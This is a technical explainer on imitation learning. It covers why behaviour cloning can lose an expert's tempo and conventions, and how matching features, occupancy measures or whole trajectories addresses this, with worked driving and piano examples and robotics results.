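# Imitating demonstrations by matching features, trajectories and successor representations instead of single actions

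## What imitation learning copies, and what style means

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recorded examples of an expert, often a person but sometimes another program. It suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify, such as driving through traffic, folding a cardboard box or writing a polite reply. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the methods into those that copy the expert's behaviour directly and those that infer the objective behind it.

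A recording of an expert also contains things the task did not require, such as the expert's pace, habits and courtesies towards other people. A learner can complete the task without copying any of these.

### The terms, on a familiar route

A woman drives to work by the same route every morning. At any moment, her state $s$ includes her position and speed, the cars around her, and the colour of the light ahead. Her action $a$ is an angle of the wheel and a pressure on a pedal. Her action and the behaviour of everyone else on the road produce the next state. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

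Her policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy that depends only on the current state is memoryless, or "Markovian". Hers probably isn't, since she drives differently after ten minutes stuck behind a lorry. The sequence of states and actions from her garage to the office car park, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, is a trajectory. A demonstration is a recording of a trajectory, with or without the actions. A roadside camera, for example, records the car's path but not how she uses the pedals. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, use "demonstration" more narrowly, for a single state-action pair.

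A reward $R(s,a)$ is a number that scores one step, for instance a large penalty for a collision and a bonus for arriving. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value. The worth of a policy is then its expected discounted total,

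$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\right].$$

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that maximises $J$, usually by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the expert's behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish it from direct copying as a way to learn why an expert acts in a certain way instead of how.

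Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving to argue for inferring the reward. A driver trades off keeping a safe following distance, maintaining a reasonable speed, staying clear of pedestrians, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Although Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, they were not confident that they could assign exact weights to these goals. Several of the goals concern how a person drives more than whether they reach their destination.

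### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning leaves the reward aside and treats imitation as prediction. An engineer collects $N$ state-action pairs from demonstrations, chooses a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and adjusts them to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Each term measures how unlikely one expert action was under the learner's policy. An action with probability 0.8 gives a term of 0.22, and one with probability 0.01 gives a term of 4.61.

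Suppose the commuter turns right at a fork on 80% of mornings. A learner that gives each direction a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. The loss is lowest when the learner gives "right" a probability of 0.8, but it is still 0.50 because the fork alone does not determine which way she will turn. The difference of 0.19 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in general, minimising this loss has the same solutions as minimising the divergence between expert and learner, averaged over the situations in which the expert supplied the data.

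Behaviour cloning is the main form of action matching, which compares the learner's and expert's actions one at a time in given states. Here, those states came from the expert's own driving. When the learner drives, its small errors can carry it into states the expert never visited, where the errors compound.

The method dates from the late 1980s, when Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, trained a small neural network to steer a van. The network first learned from 1,200 simulated road images with computed steering directions, and by 1991 it was learning from a human driver's steering. The method is now routine in robotics. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, for example, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released 3,553 hours of people remotely operating two-armed robots on 195 tasks. It is also routine in language models, where it is called supervised fine-tuning.

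In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the same. Training on single tokens does copy some style. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training after the first stage, a model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples learns their format, their phrasing and the structure of a good answer, but not why the expert's path was good or what to do when no example fits.

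*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is the default way to adapt these models to a particular robot. Most of them have the further handicap of observing only the current time step, so they have no record of how long they have already waited unless the current image shows it.

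### Features and occupancy measures

To talk about the manner of a drive, one has to measure something other than single actions. A feature, written $\phi$, is a number computed from a state, a step or a whole trajectory: the speed, the gap to the car in front, a 1 whenever the driver changes lane and a 0 otherwise, the number of stops in the trip. For a feature of single steps, the expected discounted total under a policy is

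$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

With several features, $\phi$ and $\mu$ become lists of numbers. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the driver's hidden reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under that assumption, the totals $\mu(\pi)$ are all we need to know about a policy to compute its worth.

The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less. Write $p_t(s,a)$ for the probability that a driver who follows $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The usual definition, which *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) also uses, then comes to

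$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \cdots\right].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values add up to one. Any expected feature total follows from the occupancy measure by weighting and adding:

$$\mu(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

As an example, a road has only two states, the left lane and the right lane, and a driver has two actions each second, keep lane or change lane. Two drivers each start in either lane with equal probability. The calm driver changes lane with probability 0.1 each second, and the restless driver does so with probability 0.5. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, and the feature counts lane changes.

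| Driver | Left, keep | Left, change | Right, keep | Right, change | Expected discounted lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Restless | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 |

Both drivers spend half their time in each lane, so comparing states alone can't distinguish them. Their state-action pairs do differ, and the feature expresses that difference as a single number.

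Another driver changes lane exactly every tenth second, starting the count at a random point. This driver has the same occupancy measure as the calm driver in every cell, and therefore the same feature total. But the punctual driver's lane changes are evenly spaced, while the calm driver has long quiet stretches broken by two or three changes close together. *AutoQD* (2025), a paper on generating varied behaviours, explains that under standard assumptions each memoryless policy has its own occupancy measure, so the measure completely describes behaviour among such policies. This doesn't apply to the punctual driver, who needs memory to keep count. Telling the two drivers apart requires a feature of a longer stretch, such as the variation in the time between changes.

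A model can also lose information about time because of how it divides behaviour into steps. Travel researchers use occupancy measures to predict traffic flow, multiplying the expected use of each road by the number of travellers. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of that work, cautions that when each step of a model is one decision about an activity, occupancy counts visits, and must be weighted by how long each visit lasted to measure time spent. The same is true of a road model with one step per street, where a slow driver and a fast driver each count as one visit.

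### Style, tempo and convention

Style here means regularities in how someone does a task that the success score does not determine. If the score for the commute is "arrived, no collision", then braking early, leaving wide gaps and preferring the middle lane are all style. What counts as style depends on the score, so if the score also penalized fuel use, part of the braking habit would count as performance.

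Tempo is the part of style that covers how fast the expert goes, where and how long she pauses, and how evenly her actions follow one another. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* gives an early and very clear example of imitation that loses the expert's tempo. A person drove a van at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while the network learned from the camera image and the steering. The trained network then steered the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. The network produced only a steering direction, so the policy could not copy the driver's pace, however well it predicted the steering. Nobody counted this as a failure, since the aim was to follow the road and the extra speed was welcome.

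A convention is a pattern that people follow because others expect it, though another pattern would also have worked. For example, cars in many places take turns where two lanes merge. Letting the left lane empty first would also clear the queue, but a driver who expects to take turns will move into the gap she thinks is hers. A car that pushes in still arrives, perhaps a little sooner, so its success score doesn't reflect the breach. Whether a pattern is a convention or a private habit depends on what other drivers expect, which a recording of one car may not show.

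Two quite different ways of working can produce similar scores. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared 97 people with three AI agents, which completed 50 runs each, on 30 short tasks, most of them from cognitive psychology. On 13 tasks, the final scores of people and agents did not differ significantly. For those tasks, the researchers trained one classifier to tell people from agents by the score alone and another to do it by features of the process, such as the order of clicks or the response to a loss. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the score classifier reached 0.55 and the process classifier 0.88. The agents were general-purpose models that worked from still screenshots and had no training on these participants' behaviour, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about a learner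 trained on demonstrations.

### What a demonstration can teach

One recorded commute therefore holds three lessons: what to achieve (get to the office unharmed), how to do it (this pace, these gaps) and what others expect (take turns at the merge). All three are mixed together in the same sequence of states and actions, and the recording doesn't label them. Osa and colleagues list "What should we imitate?" among the first questions for anyone designing an imitation learning system, because recordings also contain unnecessary motions that a learner should leave out. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that some tasks require the precise trajectory, while others allow a different path to a similar result.

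The first lesson may be enough for a machine working alone behind a fence. But Osa and colleagues expect robots increasingly to work alongside people, helping human operators and taking physical work off caregivers, and there the other two lessons matter in practice. People who share a space with a machine often act on a guess about its next move. A pedestrian steps off the kerb because cars at that distance normally slow down, and a worker holds out a part at the moment the arm usually comes round. If people know the machine's goal, they can predict where it will end up, but to predict where it will be in two seconds, they mostly need it to keep a regular tempo.

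Conventions carry more risk because both sides choose at once and each relies on the other. Two people meeting in a corridor can pass equally well on the left or the right, but they collide if they follow different rules. A learner that finds its own equally efficient pattern can do the task alone but fails when someone else is in the corridor.

Not every regularity is worth copying. The commuter may brake early because her brakes are worn, and a passenger would be glad if the learner dropped the habit. A sensible test is whether anyone plans around the regularity. If someone does, a learner that drops it changes the task for that person, regardless of its score.

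An engineer who wants a learner to keep such regularities does best to first find out whether the objective leaves them out or the policy lacks the memory to produce them. The engineer then chooses whether to match single actions, totals over a run, or the order and timing of events, which narrows the choice of methods. Some methods match the expected totals of chosen features, and some use successor features, which predict such totals from each state and action onward. Others align trajectories that run at different speeds, infer the constraints the expert was following, or compare features of generated text. The last step is to test the learner in rollouts, which are runs where it acts on its own, because its own choices determine which states come next only in those runs.

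## Why matching actions loses tempo and conventions

A policy that saw the whole history of a run, and gave each action exactly the probability the expert gave it, would reproduce the expert's tempo and conventions along with everything else. The probability of a run is a product over its steps. With $h_t$ for everything up to and including the state at step $t$,

$$P(\text{run}) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

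so if every factor is right, the product is right too.

Behaviour cloning usually falls short of this in three ways. First, the policy's input includes the present but not the history. Second, some errors always remain, and the loss weights them equally, however important the step. Third, the recordings contain only states that the expert reached. Each shortcoming affects rollouts differently and has its own easy remedy.

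### Missing memory

A pianist tosses a coin to choose a fast tempo (one second a note) or a slow one (two seconds a note), then plays a four-note phrase at that tempo. A clone is trained on many of these recordings, but its only input is the position in the phrase. At each position half of the recorded notes are fast, so the clone's loss is lowest when it picks fast or slow with equal probability at every note, independently of its earlier choices.

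| | Pianist | Clone that sees the position | Clone that also sees the previous note's tempo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fast notes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mean length | 6 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Variance of length | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Expected tempo changes | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Chance of a steady tempo | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |

Suppose a pianist plays four notes at a steady tempo, with every note lasting one second or every note lasting two, and both tempos equally likely. A clone that matches single actions without remembering earlier notes chooses each length independently. Its tempo can change at three places, each with probability one half, and only 2 of its 16 equally likely sequences are steady. The pianist's total time is either 4 or 8 seconds, with a variance of 4, while the clone's total has a variance of 1, or 0.25 per note. Comparing action frequencies would not reveal this difference because they match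 exactly, as they generally can for a memoryless policy. More recordings would not help either, but giving the clone the previous note's length as an input fixes the problem. The average loss per note falls from 0.69 to 0.17, and the remaining loss comes from the random choice of the first note's length.

Matching actions loses conventions in the same way. Suppose a driver at a merge always lets one car in and then goes. After the first car has merged, another is waiting and the scene looks as it did before. The recordings therefore contain "wait" and "go" equally often for the same scene, and a memoryless clone does each with probability one half. It lets in one car on average, as the driver does, but it lets in none on half of its runs and two or more on a quarter, so it takes turns correctly on only a quarter of its runs.

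A pause is the simplest example of tempo, because the scene stays the same while time passes. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated robot arm that opens a drawer. The human operators stopped for several steps when the gripper reached the handle, perhaps to check the grip, and then pulled. On one held-out demonstration, a memoryless clone predicted the operator's actions about as well as a clone that worked from an older observation, except at the pause, around step 80, where the memoryless clone's error was much higher.

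If the expert always waits ten steps and then moves, the demonstrations of the paused scene contain ten waits for every move. A memoryless clone therefore learns to wait with probability 10/11 at each step. Its pauses also average ten steps, but it skips the pause on 9% of runs, waits at least twenty steps on 15%, and waits exactly ten on only 3.5%.

People also rely on memory to commit to a plan. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues note in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) that someone steering around an obstacle ties each action to earlier ones to stay on the left or the right. They prove that cloning can match such an expert's distribution at each time step, given a strong enough generative model and low-level controllers that hold the robot near a demonstrated path. Matching at each time step doesn't ensure that the clone commits to a plan as the expert does. The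 four-note clone also matches the pianist at each time step, because it is as likely as she is to play any given note fast.

### Chunks of actions and longer context

In action chunking, a popular remedy in robotics that adds no memory, the policy predicts a sequence of actions and executes several of them "open loop", meaning without using new observations. The number of actions it executes before using a new observation is the execution horizon. A piano clone that chose all four notes at once would keep a steady tempo, while one that chose them two at a time would be steady half of the time. Chunking also slows reactions. A robot that executes eight actions at ten per second doesn't respond to new camera images for 0.8 seconds.

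In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether chunking works because it makes up for missing memory. They trained diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, on camera images from four simulated tasks: screwing a leg into a table, pushing a T-shaped block to a target, fitting a gear among other gears, and completing any four of seven kitchen chores. Each policy saw two frames, predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them. One set of demonstrations came from people, and the other came from memoryless experts, which were hand-written programs on three tasks and a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the block task.

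When policies learned from human demonstrations, success rose and then fell as the execution horizon grew. Policies that learned from memoryless experts did best when they executed one action at a time, and their success declined almost steadily as the horizon grew. When the researchers gave the program human-like habits on the table task, the peak moved back to an intermediate horizon. These habits were hidden offsets in its path, delays of up to 16 steps before it moved to the next stage, and a hidden number of alignment movements. The kitchen comparison is less controlled because the policy that learned from the memoryless expert also received the order of the chores as input.

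The failures at short horizons looked like memory loss. Robots hovered over the table leg and repeated the approach without gripping it. In the kitchen, an arm on its way to the light switch veered towards a knob and collided. Diffusion policies also tend to overfit instead of learning the expert's true probabilities. Zeng and colleagues found that a policy that had repeated a cycle once was likely to repeat it many times, so a pause can last until the time limit.

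If missing memory is the cause, giving the policy more past frames should let it observe more often. This was true with 200 human demonstrations of the table task, where the two-frame policy did best executing six actions at a time and policies with 16 or 20 frames did best with one or two. But the longer history can add little over a two-frame policy with a well-chosen chunk length. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with human-like habits, the best long-context policies reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy.

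The same pattern appeared in two real tasks with a pair of robot arms: tipping exactly one pill out of a bottle, and sliding a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the slip. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Frames seen | Pill, 2 actions | Pill, 4 actions | Pill, 8 actions | Paper, 2 actions | Paper, 4 actions | Paper, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
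| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

With only twenty trials, the 95% interval around the 90% result is wide, running from 70% to 97%. The reversal between two and eight frames is more convincing than any single result. With two frames, the longest chunks did best on both tasks, and with eight frames, the shortest did.

All these figures measure success but not tempo, so a robot that grips the table leg after a pause of the wrong length still counts as successful. The experiments show that missing memory can make robots fail, but they don't show how closely the long-context policies reproduced the operators' timing.

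### What a longer memory costs

A longer history gives the clone more opportunities for causal confusion, in which a learner relies on something that merely accompanies the expert's action in the recordings instead of on its cause. The recent past contains many things that accompany the next action, because people mostly keep doing what they were doing. If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the recorder takes ten steps a second, a clone that repeats the last action will be wrong only once, when the light turns green. Repeating the last tempo is exactly right for the pianist, but a driving clone that repeats its last action will never set off once it has stopped.

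*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports this happening in simulated cars that received only one camera image and the current speed. In the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stayed stopped, and the clones learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. Some of them stopped and failed to restart, which the researchers called the inertia problem. The share of runs that ended this way grew with more training data. The researchers then trained the network to predict the car's speed as well, which made it rely more on visual cues such as traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck.

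Longer context also requires more data. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies conditioned on the full history typically perform very poorly, and they suspect this is because the range of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the history. In the robot trials above, 12 frames did no better than 8 at short horizons and usually did worse. In one simulator's version of the block task, longer context substantially lowered the success rate. Zeng and colleagues suspect causal confusion, because the plain rendering made different situations look alike.

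The easiest remedy is therefore usually to add one well-chosen number to the policy's input, such as the previous note's tempo, the seconds since the car stopped, or whether a car has already merged ahead. When nobody knows what is missing, a modestly longer history is a sensible start, and Zeng and colleagues suggest four to eight frames with correspondingly shorter execution horizons. It also helps to try several saved versions of the policy, because on the pill task the last version saved in training had a success rate up to 40% lower than an earlier one.

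### Equal weight on every step

If a driver has to give way at one step in 1,000, a policy that never gives way but otherwise matches the driver chooses the right action 99.9% of the time. It is an excellent copy by that measure, even though it breaks the convention every time the convention applies.

Behaviour cloning minimises a logarithmic loss, which is stricter than a count of errors but has the same weakness. Suppose a driver should give way on one step in 1,000, and the clone does so with probability 0.01. Raising this to 0.99 lowers the average loss by $\ln(99)/1000$, or about 0.0046. Raising the probability of the right action on all the ordinary steps from 0.990 to 0.995 lowers it by about 0.0050. A barely visible improvement in lane keeping therefore reduces the loss slightly more than learning to give way.

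This fault differs from missing memory because the loss is still lowest for a policy that gives way. A flexible enough model would eventually learn to do so from enough varied data, but more of the same data may not help. Codevilla and colleagues describe real driving as a few simple behaviours plus a long tail of reactions to rare events, and they warn that the simple behaviours can dominate the objective. They trained clones on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving, and the 10-hour clones did best in most of their test conditions. The clones also reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were more common in the recordings. Causal confusion also contributed to these results, so they don't isolate the effect of rare steps having little weight in the objective.

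In rollouts, a policy with this fault looks right until the rare situation arrives, then goes wrong in the same way nearly every time. Its average speed, average gap and success rate can all look normal.

The direct remedy is to weight the rare situation more heavily or to record more of it. If the steps at which the driver must give way count 100 times, they make up 9% of the total weight instead of 0.1%. The extra weight should apply to every example of the situation, whatever the driver did in it. Suppose the expert gives way 1% of the time in some scene. Counting only the "give way" examples 100 times would teach the clone to give way there about half of the time, whereas counting every example of the scene 100 times keeps the rate at 1%. Both remedies require knowing beforehand which situations matter.

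### Drift into unfamiliar states

If errors are independent, a clone that errs on 1% of steps has a $0.99^{100} = 0.37$ chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Errors compound in a rollout, whereas in an ordinary prediction task the runs with errors would contain only a wrong answer or two.

The classic bound on the damage goes back to Ross and Bagnell (2010), and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate it. A run has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's at step $t$, in states the expert reaches, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these over the run. Until the clone's first error its run coincides with the expert's, so the chance that the first error falls at step $t$ is at most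 $\varepsilon_t$. After that error the clone may lose every remaining reward, of which there are $H-t+1$. The imitation gap, the expert's expected reward minus the clone's, is therefore at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1)\;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon H^2.$$

With an error rate of 0.001 at every step, the first sum allows a loss of 5 points out of 100 on a run of 100 steps, and 20 out of 200 on a run of 200 steps. Ross and Bagnell found a three-state problem in which the loss grows this fast. For the driver who never gives way, with one error in 1,000 steps, $\varepsilon H^2$ equals the whole reward of a 1,000-step run, so the bound doesn't rule out losing all of it.

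If errors are easy to undo, so that a single wrong action reduces later reward by at most $\mu$, an interactive method called DAgger can reduce the bound's growth to $\mu H$. The learner acts, the expert labels the right action in each state the learner reached, and the learner continues training on the enlarged dataset. This works well when an expert is available, but a person may find it hard to say what they would have done when they were not in control.

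Drift looks gradual in rollouts. The clone resembles the expert for the first few seconds, and its gaps and tempo go wrong later. Other people can speed up the drift. If the clone leaves a gap slightly too wide, another car may move into it, and the clone then faces traffic that the expert's driving never produced.

### When the square disappears, and when growth is worse

Foster and colleagues showed that the reward gap between expert and clone need not grow with the square of the horizon $H$. Their argument considers disagreements over whole runs instead of single steps. Let $\rho$ be the probability that clone and expert disagree anywhere in a run, and $R$ the largest total reward a run can earn. The gap is at most $R\rho$. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, $\rho$ is the same whether the expert or the clone chooses the actions, because the two runs coincide until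 the first disagreement. Moving from the expert's states to the clone's therefore adds no extra factor of $H$.

The logarithmic loss keeps $\rho$ small because it fits the probability of each whole recorded run. With $n$ runs and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the gap is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a million candidates, 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, this comes to 14% of $R$, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

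The result assumes that the expert's own policy is among the candidates, that the policy shares its parameters across steps, and that $R$ stays fixed. Without shared parameters, the number of candidates grows with the horizon. If every step can earn a full point, $R$ equals $H$ and the gap grows in proportion to the horizon. For experts who act partly at random, convergence is slower, and the number of runs needed can again grow with $H^2$. In experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap did not increase with the horizon. The guarantee does not cover the pianist, because no policy based only on the position in the phrase plays as she does.

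When actions are continuous, a clone that steers a thousandth of a degree away from the expert counts as disagreeing, so $\rho$ is close to 1 however good the clone is. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which $n$ examples reduce the average distance from the expert to about $1/n$ while the chance of an exact match stays at zero.

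Small deviations from the expert can grow even in a system that damps disturbances. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed problems with a smooth expert and dynamics in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Their result covers every method that learns only from recordings and returns a smooth, memoryless policy whose random noise, if any, is the same in every state. For each such method, on at least one of the problems, the error in rollouts of $H$ steps is of the order of $1.05^H$ times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps that factor is about 131. The construction uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings do not show which system the clone is in.

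This is a worst case, and the simulated walker, which also has continuous actions, shows that many problems are milder. The proof does not cover policies that use action chunks or other memory, change abruptly between states, or vary their randomness from state to state, as diffusion policies do, so these may avoid the problem. Recordings that cover a broad enough area around the expert's path also prevent it. If the system itself is unstable, however, changing the policy does not help, and only different recordings can.

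Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, developed two of these escapes into remedies. For systems that are stable without feedback, they proved that executing sufficiently long chunks, which can still be short, keeps the rollout error within a constant factor of the training error, whatever the horizon. A robot arm that receives target positions and has a fast low-level controller to reach them typically meets the stability condition. For other systems, they added small random disturbances to the expert's actions during some of the recordings, but stored the actions the expert intended. The data then include the expert's recoveries. This method needs only one round of recording, so it takes less work than DAgger.

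### Whether chunking repairs memory or drift

The proof by Zhang and colleagues assumes a memoryless expert and a fully visible state, so missing memory can't explain why chunks help there. In experiments on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated assembly task, they also found that executing slightly longer chunks drastically improved success with 100 demonstrations and full state information. This seems to contradict the finding that policies trained on memoryless experts do best without chunks.

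Zeng and colleagues studied the conflict on the table task by reducing drift in several ways. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the memoryless program did best when it executed four actions at a time, as Zhang and colleagues would predict. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best horizon shifted only slightly. They then ran three rounds of a DAgger variant in which a person marked the moment a run went wrong and the expert took over from there, adding 40 corrections per round. The best horizon moved slightly for the memoryless expert and not noticeably for the program with human-like habits. The corrections fixed missed insertions but not the endless realigning, because they contained the same hidden delays. A test with random disturbances showed no clear shift either, though the researchers do not consider it a clean comparison.

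They offer two explanations for the Tool Hang result. One is the small number of demonstrations, and the other is that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, so discarding its failures may have left runs that no longer came from a memoryless policy. Their result with 100 demonstrations supports the first explanation, but they did not test the second.

Lazzati and colleagues give memory a smaller role in explaining why chunking helps. Across 90 simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each, they found little correlation between how much an expert's behaviour depended on the past and how much chunking helped. They also trained "delayed" policies, which choose a single action at every step but from an observation several steps old. These succeeded 94% of the time, against 89% for chunked policies and 69% for memoryless ones. They argue that an older observation helps with drift because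 the robot had strayed less at that point. A delay can also reproduce a pause of fixed length, but it wouldn't help with the pianist, since you can't tell her tempo from an old position in the phrase any better than from the current one.

The amount of data explains much of this disagreement. The studies that stress drift used 50 to 100 demonstrations per task, while the study that stresses memory mostly used 200 or more. Chunking probably fixes both problems, and drift probably matters more when there are few demonstrations. But the direct comparison covers only one simulated task, so an engineer should repeat it on their own task.

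### Telling the faults apart

Most of the work needs only held-out demonstrations, which are recordings not used in training. Drift cannot cause the errors measured on them, because the expert reached every state they contain.

1. Measure the loss separately for the situations that matter, such as merges, pauses and changes of tempo. If it is high there and low elsewhere, retrain with those situations weighted more heavily. A clear fall in their held-out loss points to equal weighting.

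2. If the loss stays high, add a candidate for the missing memory, such as the time since the last stop, and retrain. A fall like the one from 0.69 to 0.17 in the piano example points to missing memory. Then check the new clone in rollouts, because causal confusion can also lower the held-out loss.

3. In the rollouts, compare the spread of each feature with the expert's, as well as its mean. Correct average lengths with the wrong variance, or with too many changes of tempo, suggest that some memory is still missing.

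4. Start rollouts from several points along the demonstrations, and give the clone the frames that came before each point. If it behaves like the expert at first and worse as the run goes on, wherever it started, the fault is drift. Ask the expert to correct some of the states it reached, or record new demonstrations with small disturbances.

Drift comes last because its remedies take the most effort, and because an expert with hidden habits will give corrections that are as ambiguous to a memoryless clone as the original demonstrations.

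## Choosing which level of behaviour to match

The pianist's memoryless clone, which picks a new tempo for every note, plays as many fast notes as she does, and its four-note phrases average six seconds, as hers do. An engineer who compares only those numbers will think the clone is perfect. Comparing whole phrases, or the spread of their lengths, reveals the error. These finer comparisons usually require more recordings or more access to the environment.

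| The learner matches | Policies this tells apart | What the engineer needs | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in given states | Those that choose differently where the expert went | Recorded states and actions | Where the learner's own errors take it |
| Expected feature totals | Those with different averages of the chosen features | Recordings that show the features; rollouts or a model of the environment | Anything outside the features; spread and order |
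| Occupancy measure | Those that visit state-action pairs at different average rates | Recorded states and actions; rollouts or a model | Spread, order and steadiness |
| Distribution of one quantity per run | Those in which that quantity varies differently | Complete runs; a definition of the quantity; usually a policy with memory | Everything the quantity leaves out |
| Distribution of whole trajectories | All that behave differently | Complete runs, sometimes exponentially many | Nothing that the recordings show |

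Targets further down the table are generally stronger, but there are exceptions. A clone can match the distribution of phrase lengths exactly and still play wrong notes, which occupancy matching would prevent. And if the expert uses no memory, a learner that matches its actions perfectly in every state the expert reaches also matches every target further down.

Action matching needs only the recorded demonstrations. Matching feature totals or occupancy also requires knowing which states the learner reaches, so the engineer must either let the learner act in the environment or know the transition probabilities well enough to calculate where it would go.

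The best-known way to match occupancy is adversarial imitation learning, which Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, describe as a loop. The learner produces rollouts, a classifier learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner then trains by reinforcement learning on the reward

$$\log\frac{d^{E}(s,a)}{d^{\pi}(s,a)},$$

where $d^E$ is the expert's occupancy measure and $d^\pi$ the learner's. The classifier supplies an estimate of the ratio. If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the learner does, that pair earns a reward of $\ln 3$, or 1.10. Once the visits agree everywhere, the reward is zero everywhere.

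If the recordings don't include actions, the engineer can still match how often one state follows another. This is enough to distinguish a calm driver from a restless one, because a lane change appears as a left-lane state followed by a right-lane state. Burnwal and colleagues note that a learner with different dynamics, such as a robot with worn joints or a heavier load, may not be able to follow the expert's exact sequence of states. Methods for that case match only how often the expert visits each state, so they lose some information about tempo.

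### Every policy has a memoryless counterpart

Any policy, however long its memory, has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy. The result for finite sets of states and actions goes back to Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) extends it to infinite sets, and to problems without discounting as long as the expected visits meet a finiteness condition.

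The proof for the finite case is short. Write $d^\pi(s)$ for the discounted share of time that a policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. A policy can be in $s$ because it started there or because it arrived from another state, so

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} d^\pi(s',a')\,p(s\mid s',a').$$

This is true of every policy, with or without memory, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Now define a memoryless policy that takes each action as often as $\pi$ does on average in that state:

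$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^\pi(s)}.$$

Replacing $d^\pi(s',a')$ with $d^\pi(s')\,\tilde\pi(a'\mid s')$ turns the first equation into a set of linear equations in which the only action probabilities are those of $\tilde\pi$. The state visits of $\tilde\pi$ satisfy the same equations, which have only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. The two policies therefore have the same visit frequencies for every state and every state-action pair.

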